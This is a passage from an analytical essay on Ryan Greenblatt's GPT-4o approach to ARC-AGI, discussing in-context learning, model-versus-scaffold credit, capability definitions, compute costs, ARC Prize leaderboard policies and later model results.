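Examples in the prompt can still help a model whose weights are fixed, even if this kind of learning is weak. Akyürek and colleagues also tested BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. Their model scored 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% after training on those examples. Some of the gain from the prompt examples may have come from showing the model the expected answer format, which would be a rather trivial kind of learning.

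Chollet welcomed test-time training as a remedy for models' inability to learn at runtime, yet he described it to Patel as "very shallow recombination" of building blocks that the model already contains. If recombining these blocks counts as learning when it changes the weights, it should arguably also count when it happens in the activations. Chollet's argument depends on whether prompted models recombine the blocks at all, and on how extensively they can do so.

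### Finding a stored rule or working out a new one

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what was in GPT-4o's training data. Researchers can study the question more cleanly in small systems, where they choose every training task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes recognising which known task a prompt contains from doing well on tasks absent from training, and finds a trade-off in how to design the training data.

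*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a simple system acquires both abilities. One experiment has 16 training tasks. Each task is a hidden linear rule defined by five numbers, and each prompt gives examples of one rule. The ideal strategy for these 16 tasks is a small-scale version of Chollet's program store, in which the system assumes that every prompt comes from one of the tasks and applies that rule.

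The system learns in three phases. It first learns the average of the training rules. It then learns an approximate way of working out a rule from the examples, which also works for rules outside the 16 training rules. Finally, it memorises the training rules. The same kind of system can therefore work out a new rule or retrieve an old one, depending on how long it has trained.

Training on a wide variety of tasks seems to favour the more general solution. Cole and Osman cite earlier research in which variety helped models avoid memorisation, and say this fits their own experience. GPT-4o's training was far more varied than training on 16 linear rules, but that is only weak evidence about what it learned to do.

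*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained on problems in which it repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. With its weights frozen, the agent then faces problems in which the opposite options are best, and its choices still improve as it sees more results. Memory of particular tasks can't easily explain this, because remembering the best options from training would have led the agent to choose badly. It must have acquired some way of learning from results.

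Chollet could say that this way of learning is itself a stored program. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly describes in-context learning as a learning algorithm that the model acquires in pretraining and then applies to the data in a prompt. It adds that this cannot work if the new tasks are totally unrelated to those in pretraining, which fits Chollet's emphasis on familiarity. But if the stored program is a procedure for working out rules from examples, running it is learning, and the idea of a program store no longer conflicts with Greenblatt's conclusion.

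These studies are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn. They are much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o did so on ARC-AGI, since linear rules and payoff problems are very different from coloured grids.

The revision step in Greenblatt's own experiment is more relevant. GPT-4o's corrections added about 11 points more than fresh attempts would have. The feedback came from running a program that GPT-4o had just written, so it was new information, and GPT-4o used it without any change to its weights. That is learning in Greenblatt's sense, but GPT-4o may have learned about a bug in its program rather than about the puzzle. If most of the successful corrections fixed slips such as off-by-one errors, a stored debugging skill would explain them. The case against Chollet would be much stronger if many of them replaced a wrong rule with the right one. Greenblatt does not say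 in his post how many there were of each kind.

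## How much of the score belongs to the model

Much of the credit might belong to Greenblatt even if GPT-4o learned something from each puzzle, because he had prepared the puzzles for it. A reader of Redwood Research's blog found it odd to credit GPT-4o with the intelligence rather than Greenblatt, who had cleverly reshaped the problem, and added that a language model "doesn't build systems". In the comments on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, one critic called the result the work of a "human-AI system". Another thought it showed that a person who knows this style of puzzle can devise a way to offload some of the work to GPT-4o. JWS made the same objection on the EA Forum, citing the redrawn grids, the handwritten reasoning and the code around the model.

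Critics argue that Greenblatt did the part that takes intelligence when he wrote the prompts and code, and left GPT-4o with a much easier problem. The objection cannot mean that he solved the test puzzles himself, since he wrote both beforehand.

Greenblatt agreed that some of the credit was his. He said the method would be much worse without careful optimisation and would not work at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. But he thought it misleading to say that he had done the cognitive work just because he had given the model examples and many attempts. In September 2024, ARC Prize likewise attributed the top score on its public leaderboard to "clever techniques in addition to cutting edge models".

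### The child, the blind solver and the moon landing

Greenblatt defended his view with analogies. In one, a child left in the woods and never taught anything would grow up to be a much worse programmer, so society deserves some of the credit for a programmer's ability and the programmer's brain deserves the rest. This fits the handwritten examples in the prompt, since they did not give away the rules of the test tasks, and a teacher does not get credit for everything a student later does with a method. But a child remembers lessons and uses them elsewhere, whereas GPT-4o needs the same long prompt for every new sample, and much of that prompt is useless outside ARC-AGI. The reader who had raised the objection suggested that the learner is a larger system made up of the model and its teaching material.

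JWS replied that a stranded child would still use its general intelligence to survive, while a hard drive containing GPT-4o would just rust. Greenblatt answered that a knowledgeable person who is completely paralysed also does nothing until someone gives them control of a device. This disagreement is about whether GPT-4o acts on its own initiative, which has little to do with whether it can work out a puzzle's rule when asked.

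Greenblatt also pointed out that he would do much worse on the puzzles if he lost his sight. This is a good analogy for the text versions of the grids, which made up for GPT-4o's poor vision, but not for the rest of the method, because sighted people don't solve the puzzles by writing and running thousands of programs.

He imagined a sceptic who denies that humans sent anyone to the moon because it was really humans plus culture, organisations and science. The example shows that someone who needs help can still deserve credit. But people created the culture, organisations and science themselves, while GPT-4o did not help design its scaffold.

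This difference has narrowed with newer models. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had frontier models build their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize released this set of interactive games in 2026, and players have to discover each game's rules and goal. Each model wrote a harness, used it on five games and revised it twice. Over 27 attempts, the harnesses' scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Language models can now build such systems, but not reliably. The gains on the five practice games were also larger than the gains on other games.

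Another of Greenblatt's analogies supports his critics' case at least as much as his own. He noted that one can build systems around people that remove most of the interesting intelligence from a task. A worker who follows a detailed checklist may do a job correctly without understanding it. The dispute is largely about how much GPT-4o resembled that worker.

### Swapping the model or the scaffold

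Another participant in the EA Forum discussion pointed out that if the intelligence came from Greenblatt, as JWS thought, a weaker model in the same scaffold should do about as well. One can also test this view by keeping the model and changing the scaffold.

| Change | Score barely changes | Score falls a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold, weaker model | The scaffold does the work, or the task is easy for both models | The score depends on something the stronger model can do |
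| Same model, simpler scaffold | The model can do the task with little help | The score depends on the help |

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case in which all the credit belongs to the harness, because its code never calls the model. An automatic process evolved this harness for a small Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. The code contains a table of where 47 kinds of objects are likely to be, and fixed recipes such as using the fridge to cool something.

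Greenblatt's scaffold relies on a model to write the programs it runs. He expected GPT-2 or GPT-3 to score almost nothing in it, because they can hardly code, and a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4o, such as Llama 3 70B, to lose fewer points. His post doesn't report a test of this. The closest evidence is from Pourcel and colleagues, whose similar search scored 11 points higher with the largest of three Qwen models than with the smallest. This suggests that the score depends on which code-writing model is used.

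Swapping the scaffold instead of the model also made a large difference. On the public evaluation set, GPT-4o solved 9% of the tasks under direct prompting and 42% in ARC Prize's rerun of Greenblatt's method. Because the score depends heavily on both the model and the scaffold, the two swaps do not show what percentage of the credit belongs to each.

| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
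|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 42% |

Removing the model lowers the score by 42 points and removing the scaffold lowers it by 33. These add up to more than the whole score because most of the successes require both the model to write a correct program and the scaffold's check to identify it.

Game theory has a standard way of dividing such a total, called the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. Here it gives

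model: ½ × [(9 − 0) + (42 − 0)] = 25.5 points

scaffold: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (42 − 9)] = 16.5 points

so GPT-4o gets 61% of the credit. But this compares GPT-4o with having no model at all. Suppose the comparison is instead with a small model that scores 1% alone and 14% with the scaffold, roughly what the smallest Qwen model scored in Pourcel and colleagues' search. GPT-4o's contribution is then ½ × [(9 − 1) + (42 − 14)] = 18 points, and the scaffold's is ½ × [(14 − 1) + (42 − 9)] = 23. GPT-4o's share falls to 44%, although nothing about its performance has changed. Any percentage of credit depends on a choice of comparison like this one.

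A scaffold's effect on the score varies by model, and it can even be negative. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model working in a simple loop with no memory between tasks solved 31 of 100 held-out tasks generated from ARC-AGI-1 training rules. In a more elaborate harness it solved only 18, because it struggled to use the harness. After training it solved 47 to 52, and some of what it had learned was how to operate the harness.

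### Removing a handicap and adding an ability

Some parts of a scaffold make up for a weakness in the model, while others do something the model cannot do at all. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a solver without the weakness would still benefit. Someone who can see the grid doesn't need a list of its red cells, but almost anyone would benefit from running thousands of programs to find out which ones reproduce the examples.

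*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's handicap by comparing two success rates. The model's "natural capability" on a task is how often it succeeds when it has to handle the preliminary steps itself. Its "intrinsic capability" is how often it succeeds when the tester supplies the correct results of those steps. Reading the grids is a preliminary step in an ARC task, so the difference between the two rates shows how much misreading them lowers the model's success rate.

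Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, similarly tried to separate perception from rule-finding. They gave GPT-4o images of puzzles from Mini-ARC, a simplified version with smaller grids and fewer colours. In the standard test, it answered directly. In the two-stage test, it first described each image in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule, and then attempted the task with the descriptions added. Its score rose from 8.05% to 20.13%.

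The researchers also read through the model's reasoning on 50 tasks and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

| Result on 50 Mini-ARC tasks | Direct answer | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Misread a demonstration or test grid | 39 | 24 |
| Found or applied the rule wrongly | 5 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from this and similar counts on two other sets of puzzles that about 80% of failures come from perception. Better vision alone would not necessarily fix that many. The descriptions reduced the number of tasks with perception errors by 15, but correct answers rose by only seven and reasoning errors rose by eight. Roughly half of the misread tasks apparently also had a reasoning problem, which the counts missed because they included only the earliest error in each task.

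The effect was stronger on ACRE, where the solver has to infer which objects make a board light up. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% by itself, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the gap between the two models came from perception. ACRE's rules are quite different from ARC-AGI's, though, and better vision may not help as much where the rule is harder to find.

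On ARC-AGI itself, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that simply showing models the grids as images lowers their scores, because they then apply the rules less precisely. Images helped the models notice overall patterns, but they carried out rules more exactly when working from text. Combining the two improved on text alone by up to 4.33%. Wang and colleagues' figures for images therefore do not apply to tests in which the model reads digits.

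These studies support Greenblatt's complaint about GPT-4o's vision, but judging by his own figures, correcting for it seems to account for only part of his score. The score rose by five tasks when he moved from plain to elaborate text forms, and by another 20 with further sampling and revision. Even the first prompt included a plain text grid, which may already have removed much of the handicap. Revision is harder to classify, because the list of wrong cells helps a model that cannot see its mistakes, but a computer has to run the program to produce that list.

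### Whether the system was neurosymbolic

Chollet had long recommended combining a trained model with program search, so one commenter on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* argued that it was unfair to treat the result as a defeat for him. The commenter quoted him as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbols or rules. Chollet put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in the same category.

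Greenblatt accepted the definition, but it covers any approach that uses a Python interpreter, so he thought it made it uninteresting to claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. He wrote that, by the same logic, one could say that evolution did not create intelligent software engineers, because people are much worse at the job without an interpreter.

The participant replied that the claim would still be refuted if a language model got a high score by reading the puzzles and returning the answers directly. The reply is fair because direct prompting is a common way to use a model, and GPT-4o did badly at it. The label still excludes something, though less than its name might suggest.

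Reasoning models have since come close to solving all of ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize tests them without giving them code tools. That seems to refute the claim, unless the companies run hidden tools of their own, a possibility mentioned in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the new games. But Chollet and colleagues now interpret a model's written reasoning as a program in natural language. If producing such reasoning also counts as program search, the definition covers these models too, and Greenblatt's complaint becomes stronger.

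Chollet and Greenblatt agree that the search works only if the neural network guides it well, so the label does not help determine how much of the score is due to the model. Both views imply that a much weaker model would fail in the same scaffold.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A pianist still has the ability to play when there is no piano in the room. Similarly, GPT-4o might be able to find a rule even when it cannot see the grid properly. The analogy is less helpful for a model that finds the right program once in a thousand attempts, because someone who played a piece correctly that rarely would not be considered a pianist.

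*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by how often a model succeeds at a task. If the probability of success is below a tiny value ε, the task is effectively impossible for the model. If it is above a threshold δ, the model can solve the task reliably rather than by a lucky guess. The model solves tasks between these two thresholds only sometimes.

On many of Greenblatt's tasks, GPT-4o writes a correct program only occasionally, perhaps once in 1,000 attempts. With 8,000 attempts and a check that picks out the correct program, the system can reliably solve a task that the model almost always fails in a single attempt. Whether GPT-4o has the capability depends on δ, the success rate one requires. A critic can set δ near one half and Greenblatt can set it much lower, even if they agree on every measurement.

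*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires that a capability survive small changes in wording. It counts a capability as present if a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline:

average of m(model; question, prompt) ≥ τ,

where m is the measure of success and τ is the baseline. It calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs further training to acquire it. Since nobody trained GPT-4o further for Greenblatt's experiment, whatever ability his prompts brought out was latent in this sense. But the definition does not cover the search, which neither prompts nor steers the model and only selects from what it writes.

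*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, so a single failure cannot disprove it. Greenblatt's results have some of this stability. His four prompts used different examples and grid formats but scored within five points of one another, so GPT-4o's success did not depend on one lucky wording. However, all four were careful prompts with handwritten reasoning, far more elaborate than the prompt behind the 9% result.

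Under any of these definitions, the 9% measures GPT-4o's default performance, or how well it does when a tester makes no special effort. It would be a good measure of capability only if extra effort by the tester didn't raise the score.

### What testers can conclude

A low default score does not show that an ability is absent. OpenAI makes this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but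 neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so this looks much more like removing a handicap than supplying a solution.

Other harnesses contain more of their designers' knowledge. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The model could therefore do more than its original zero on the first game suggested, but success on one game can be a poor predictor of success on another, even with the same model, harness and kind of game.

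Greenblatt conceded in his post that a lot of elicitation could greatly improve scores on ARC-AGI without improving performance on more important and realistic tasks. In the comments, he agreed that solving the benchmark with a heavily tuned GPT-4o would not indicate general intelligence. His method did generalize to unpublished ARC-AGI puzzles, and the general approach should also work wherever there are examples to test programs against, as in the programming contests AlphaCode was built for. But the descriptions of coloured shapes and the worked examples in his prompts are specific to ARC-AGI puzzles.

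JWS suggested using ARC-AGI as one of several benchmarks, with the same model and scaffold for all of them. Greenblatt thought this reasonable and expected a general-purpose scaffold to score substantially lower. Such a test would better measure performance on unfamiliar work, because nobody could tune the scaffold to one format. It would be a poor way to rule out an ability, because that requires testers to try hard to get the model's best performance.

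### Poetiq's harness and separate listings

The question about credit arose again in late 2025, when the company Poetiq published a harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness is a refinement loop, which repeats the kind of revision that Greenblatt's method did once. ARC Prize (2025) verified that it raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31%, at $0.81 per task, to 54%, at $31 per task.

Poetiq also swapped the model, and reported that the same approach brought similar gains to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which rivalled the accuracy of the Gemini version at about twice the cost. The gains therefore did not come only from a quirk of Gemini. But both were among the strongest models of the time, so the result does not show how much the harness would help a weak one. Chollet and colleagues add that the underlying model still needs enough knowledge of the domain, and that the harnesses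 they had seen were domain-specific.

ARC Prize responded by creating a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", for harnesses around commercial models. With ARC-AGI-3 it made the separation stricter by leaving harness scores to a community leaderboard. According to the report on the games, they are meant to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that went into a system designed for the benchmark. To illustrate the difference, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

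ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, applies a similar rule to the older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model receives a task and returns a grid, with no harness and, by default, no code execution. Harness builders can submit their work to the Community Leaderboard, whose scores ARC Prize does not normally verify. The policy gives Berman's and Poetiq's entries as example submissions. ARC Prize may choose to verify exceptional open-source entries, which can lead to a place on the Verified Leaderboard. Under this policy, Greenblatt's method would start on the Community Leaderboard, and GPT-4o's main listing would be its direct-prompting score.

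ARC Prize no longer uses a single official setup for ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives two sets of scores for the model on the semi-private games, one from a standard harness and one from a provider's version. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider's version uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long records.

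| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score with labels. The standard harness is used to compare models under equal conditions, and the provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features built for it. The labels are easily lost in reporting. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the provider's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement and is due to the newer model.

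ARC Prize expects the boundary between model and harness to move. The ARC-AGI-3 report predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside commercial models, and gives written step-by-step reasoning as an example. Outside researchers first added this to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Greenblatt had to write long examples to get careful reasoning from GPT-4o. A critic could count that reasoning as part of his scaffold, but would have to count it as part of the model when a later model reasons at length without such examples.

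## How much computing a fair score may use

OpenAI billed Greenblatt about $40,000 for six days of experiments and the final run. He estimated in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that his method used over 1,000 times as much computing per task as earlier entries. He added that those entries might also have scored higher with more computing.

### What one task cost

A reader of Redwood Research's blog multiplied the 30,000-token prompt by 8,000 samples and got 240 million tokens per task. That would be right if GPT-4o read the prompt again for every sample. But OpenAI's service can read a prompt once, write many completions from it, and charge for the prompt only once. Greenblatt typically asked for 16 or 32 completions at a time, because requests for 128 tended to fail. The reader also left out what GPT-4o wrote, which averaged about 600 tokens per sample. (Greenblatt's reply gives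 the total as 480,000 tokens, but 8,000 × 600 is 4.8 million.)

With batches of 32, the full 8,160 samples take 255 requests:

input: 255 × 30,000 = 7.65 million tokens

output: 8,160 × 600 = 4.9 million tokens

The total is about 12.5 million tokens, or roughly 5% of the reader's estimate. In mid-2024 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, which gives the following costs if the revision prompts were as long as the others.

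| Samples per request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 million | 4.9 million | $1,297 |
| 16 | 15.3 million | 4.9 million | $150 |
| 32 | 7.65 million | 4.9 million | $112 |
| 128 | 1.9 million | 4.9 million | $83 |

Greenblatt attributed about half the cost to input in his post, but most of it to output in his reply on the blog. Batches of 16 fit the first description and batches of 32 fit the second.

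The estimates are also consistent with the total bill of $40,000. Greenblatt ran the final version on 100 evaluation tasks and 100 training tasks. At these prices, that would have cost $22,000 to $30,000, or somewhat less because the easier tasks skipped revision. The rest would have paid for the experiments. He thought he could have saved another 25 to 35% by stopping early on tasks that GPT-4o solved consistently.

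### ARC Prize's limits

According to Chollet and colleagues, entries to the 2024 competition could use computing worth about $10, or ten cents for each of the 100 private tasks. Greenblatt's $112 to $150 per task is 1,100 to 1,500 times as much, which agrees with his own estimate.

The public leaderboard allowed entrants to spend up to $10,000 per entry. ARC Prize refunded at most $2,500, and only for a verified record, to give entrants a reason to make their code cheaper to run. If the limit covered all 500 public and semi-private tasks, the rerun of Greenblatt's method cost no more than $20 per task on average. Running 8,160 samples per task would have cost over $40,000 in total, even in batches of 128. ARC Prize's figure of 2,048 samples for the rerun is therefore more plausible than the 8,000 that others give.

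When ARC Prize introduced the leaderboard, it argued that without the limits, anyone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI by brute-force search over a domain-specific language, and that it "wouldn't even be that expensive". Limits force researchers to deal with efficiency, which ARC Prize considers an important part of general intelligence.

The claim about brute force goes beyond the evidence. The best single brute-force entry scored 40% on the private set, and searching for longer does not help a system choose between programs that all fit the demonstrations. But the worry is reasonable, since a test that allows unlimited search may reward a large computing budget more than a good idea.

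Both limits apply only to computing at test time, and the ARC Prize rules set no limit on training beforehand. Neither the training of MindsAI's model on millions of artificial puzzles nor OpenAI's entire training run for GPT-4o would therefore count toward the limits. A developer can make a system look more efficient by moving work from the test to the training.

As of early December 2024, the best entry under the $10,000 limit had scored 53.6%, below the 55.5% that MindsAI had reached under the $10 limit, though on a different hidden set. Chollet and colleagues were surprised, and suggested that beating the benchmark might not take massive computing power. The comparison cannot show how much either entry would gain from a bigger budget, because the two used different methods and the $10 limit does not cover MindsAI's prior training. Later in December, o3-preview, an early version of an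 OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

### Which efficiency Chollet's definition counts

ARC Prize's argument relies on efficiency being part of intelligence, as it is in Chollet's 2019 definition. The full version of his formula is more specific about what kind of efficiency he meant. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is the average over those tasks of

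ω × θ × Σ p(C) × [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C).

The terms in the square brackets are all amounts of information. Chollet measures them with algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, then

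priors = [H(S) − H(S given the system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

experience = Σ [H(S given the system) − H(S given the system and the new data)] ÷ H(S),

where the second sum runs over the steps of training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains, and experience is the relevant new information it receives from the task.

Neither term depends on how much computing a system uses. H measures how long a program is, not how long it takes to run, so a system that finds the rule in a second gets the same score as one that takes a century, if both started with the same knowledge and saw the same examples. Writing more programs does not add experience either, because the task supplies no new information between attempts. All of GPT-4o's 8,160 programs were attempts to fit the same few demonstration pairs.

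Chollet deliberately left computing out of his definition of intelligence. He listed the efficient use of computing, time and energy, and the avoidance of risk, as possible additions, but he thought efficiency with information was the most useful focus for research at the time. His list includes the computing a system uses to produce a program for a task, and Greenblatt used a great deal of it.

The objection that GPT-4o searches too much therefore does not follow from the formula. Even if people solve a puzzle after considering three ideas and GPT-4o needs thousands, that difference alone does not lower GPT-4o's score. The score is lowered by GPT-4o's prior knowledge, including whatever it learned about grid programs from the internet. The handwritten examples in Greenblatt's prompts should count too, if the prompts are part of the system. But only knowledge relevant to the solution counts,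 so everything else GPT-4o knows lowers its score almost not at all.

The same reasoning applies to a brute-force search whose operations people wrote for these puzzles, because those operations are prior knowledge. A search through a general-purpose language with no prepared operations would have the least counted against its score, provided it could find programs that also worked on the test inputs. But it would need far more computing than any of the others. A tight limit on computing rules out that system and favours ones that start with more knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of what the formula rewards.

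ARC Prize can still defend its computing limits as good test design, but it has adopted a broader idea of intelligence than the 2019 formula. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" and plots scores against cost per task.

In its 2026 analysis of GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize separates cost efficiency, which is about computing, from action efficiency, which is about how much experience of a game a player needs. Action efficiency is much closer to Chollet's formula. With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but its run on the semi-private games cost about $17,000.

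### Expensive successes as early warning

Greenblatt wanted higher limits on computing, though he understood why a competition might need tight ones. He argued that if a system can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years. A benchmark that excludes expensive systems would give no advance warning of this. In the comments on his post, he suggested a limit of 10 to 100 times what a person would cost.

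His own run was within that range. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, which makes the GPT-4o method 22 to 30 times as expensive as a person. (The online workers whom LeGris and colleagues tested earned only about $2 per task, so the ratio could be higher.)

Later prices allow a test of the argument. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored close to Greenblatt's rerun. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives what it cost xAI's Grok 4 Fast to score close to his original 50%. Two systems that scored about 75% provide a second comparison.

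| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Greenblatt's method | 50% | $112–150 (estimated) |
| April 2025 | o4-mini, medium effort | 42% | $0.23 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 48.5% | $0.031 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% | $26 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.493 |

The o4-mini price is for ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are harder, so the model probably cost no more on ARC-AGI-1. Between June 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a score near 50% fell by a factor of at least 3,600, from more than 20 times the cost of a person to less than a hundredth of a person's cost. The cost of a score near 75% fell by a factor of about 50 in eleven months. ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives scores without prices, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 53.5% in July 2026, near the bottom of that year's models.

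These comparisons are rough. Greenblatt's 50% is from 100 public tasks with three guesses, and the newer models may have trained on a lot of ARC material, which would make these puzzles cheaper for them to solve than other unfamiliar problems. Reasoning models also replaced his method, which did not become thousands of times cheaper itself. But the warning did not depend on which method would become cheap. Anyone who took the expensive result in 2024 as a sign that machines would soon be cheaper than people at this task would have been right within a year and a half.

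ARC Prize reached a similar view when it tested o3-preview. It wrote that the model was not yet economical, but that readers should plan for such abilities to compete with human work fairly soon.

The argument is weaker for costs far above Greenblatt's range. At GPT-4o's 2024 prices, generating the 100 million programs thought necessary to reach 85% would cost $900,000 per task in output alone. If prices fell 4,000-fold, the cost would still be $225, which is 45 times what ARC Prize paid a person.

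ARC Prize has also compared AI costs with the cost of the energy a person's brain uses, which makes people look vastly cheaper. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, it estimates that a person's attempt costs about $12.78 in pay but only 0.067 cents in energy. Wages are the right comparison for early warning, since employers pay for people's time. Energy is more relevant to how efficiently a brain or a machine thinks. For that comparison, the price of a commercial model is a poor measure because it also covers chips, buildings and staff.

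### A score and its budget

Chollet and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that a score can no longer be assigned to an approach without stating its computing budget, because any system that searches can score higher with more computing. Greenblatt's figures illustrate this, assuming his smaller runs used prompts and answers of the same length and batches of 16 or 32.

| Samples per task | Score on public evaluation tasks | Estimated cost per task |
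|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26% | about $2 |
| about 256 (later version, two guesses) | 36% | $3.50–4.70 |
| 8,160 | 50% | $112–150 |

At 256 samples, the method cost slightly less than the $5 that ARC Prize paid people. Calling the method cheap or expensive is therefore misleading without specifying which score is meant.

In December 2024, ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of reported results, using cost as a first approximation of it. Its current policy is to calculate costs from retail prices and publish them with each model's outputs and running times. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but ARC Prize has published runs of GPT-6 Astra that cost between $17,000 and $50,000. In those runs, higher effort settings often cost less. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A report should therefore give the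 amount spent as well as the effort setting.

Dollar figures can also change after a run. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for o3-preview's cheaper run on the 400 public tasks, or $17 per task. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same run. At the table's stated price of $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880. The $66,772 figure is probably left over from an earlier repricing. Token counts are a more durable measure, at least for comparing runs of the same model.

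A complete report would therefore state the tasks, the number of guesses, the samples and tokens used per task, and the cost with the date of the prices. It would also list development costs separately and give scores at several budgets. Greenblatt published most of this, including how the score grew with the number of samples, but not a cost per task. He scored 50% on 100 public evaluation tasks with three guesses. By the estimates above, this took up to 8,160 samples, 13 to 20 million tokens and $112 to $150 per task at mid-2024 prices. The project took six days of work and about $40,000 in total.

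## What each side predicted and how it turned out

Greenblatt's post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, includes five forecasts. They can be used to test the view that the result reflected a weak ability in GPT-4o, because that ability should be stronger in better models.

| Condition | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers may fine-tune GPT-4o for a year with $10 million of computing, and solving a task costs under $100 | Beats typical online workers on the public evaluation set | 70% |
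| The same | Reaches 85% | 35% |
| A next-generation model such as GPT-5 sees much better, and someone uses it in Greenblatt's method with minor changes | Beats typical online workers | 60% |
| The same | Reaches 85% | 30% |
| None | Next-generation models that handle images as well as text substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI | 80% |

The bar for beating online workers turned out to be 64.2%, a little lower than Greenblatt had guessed.

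The unconditional forecast is the least useful for choosing between the two readings, because Chollet also expected progress from systems that combined models with search. The forecasts about reusing the method test the readings more directly, because they are about using the same search with a different model.

Chollet told Patel in the same month that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year. ARC Prize's forecast was vaguer. Its website carried the slogan "New ideas still needed" throughout the autumn of 2024. This forecast is hard to check because the slogan does not specify which ideas higher scores would require.

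### o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. ARC Prize gave o1-preview the same plain prompt as GPT-4o, and it solved 21.2% of the public evaluation set and 18% of the semi-private set. Its scores were far higher than GPT-4o's but about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It took 70 hours to run the 400 public tasks, while the two older models took 30 minutes.

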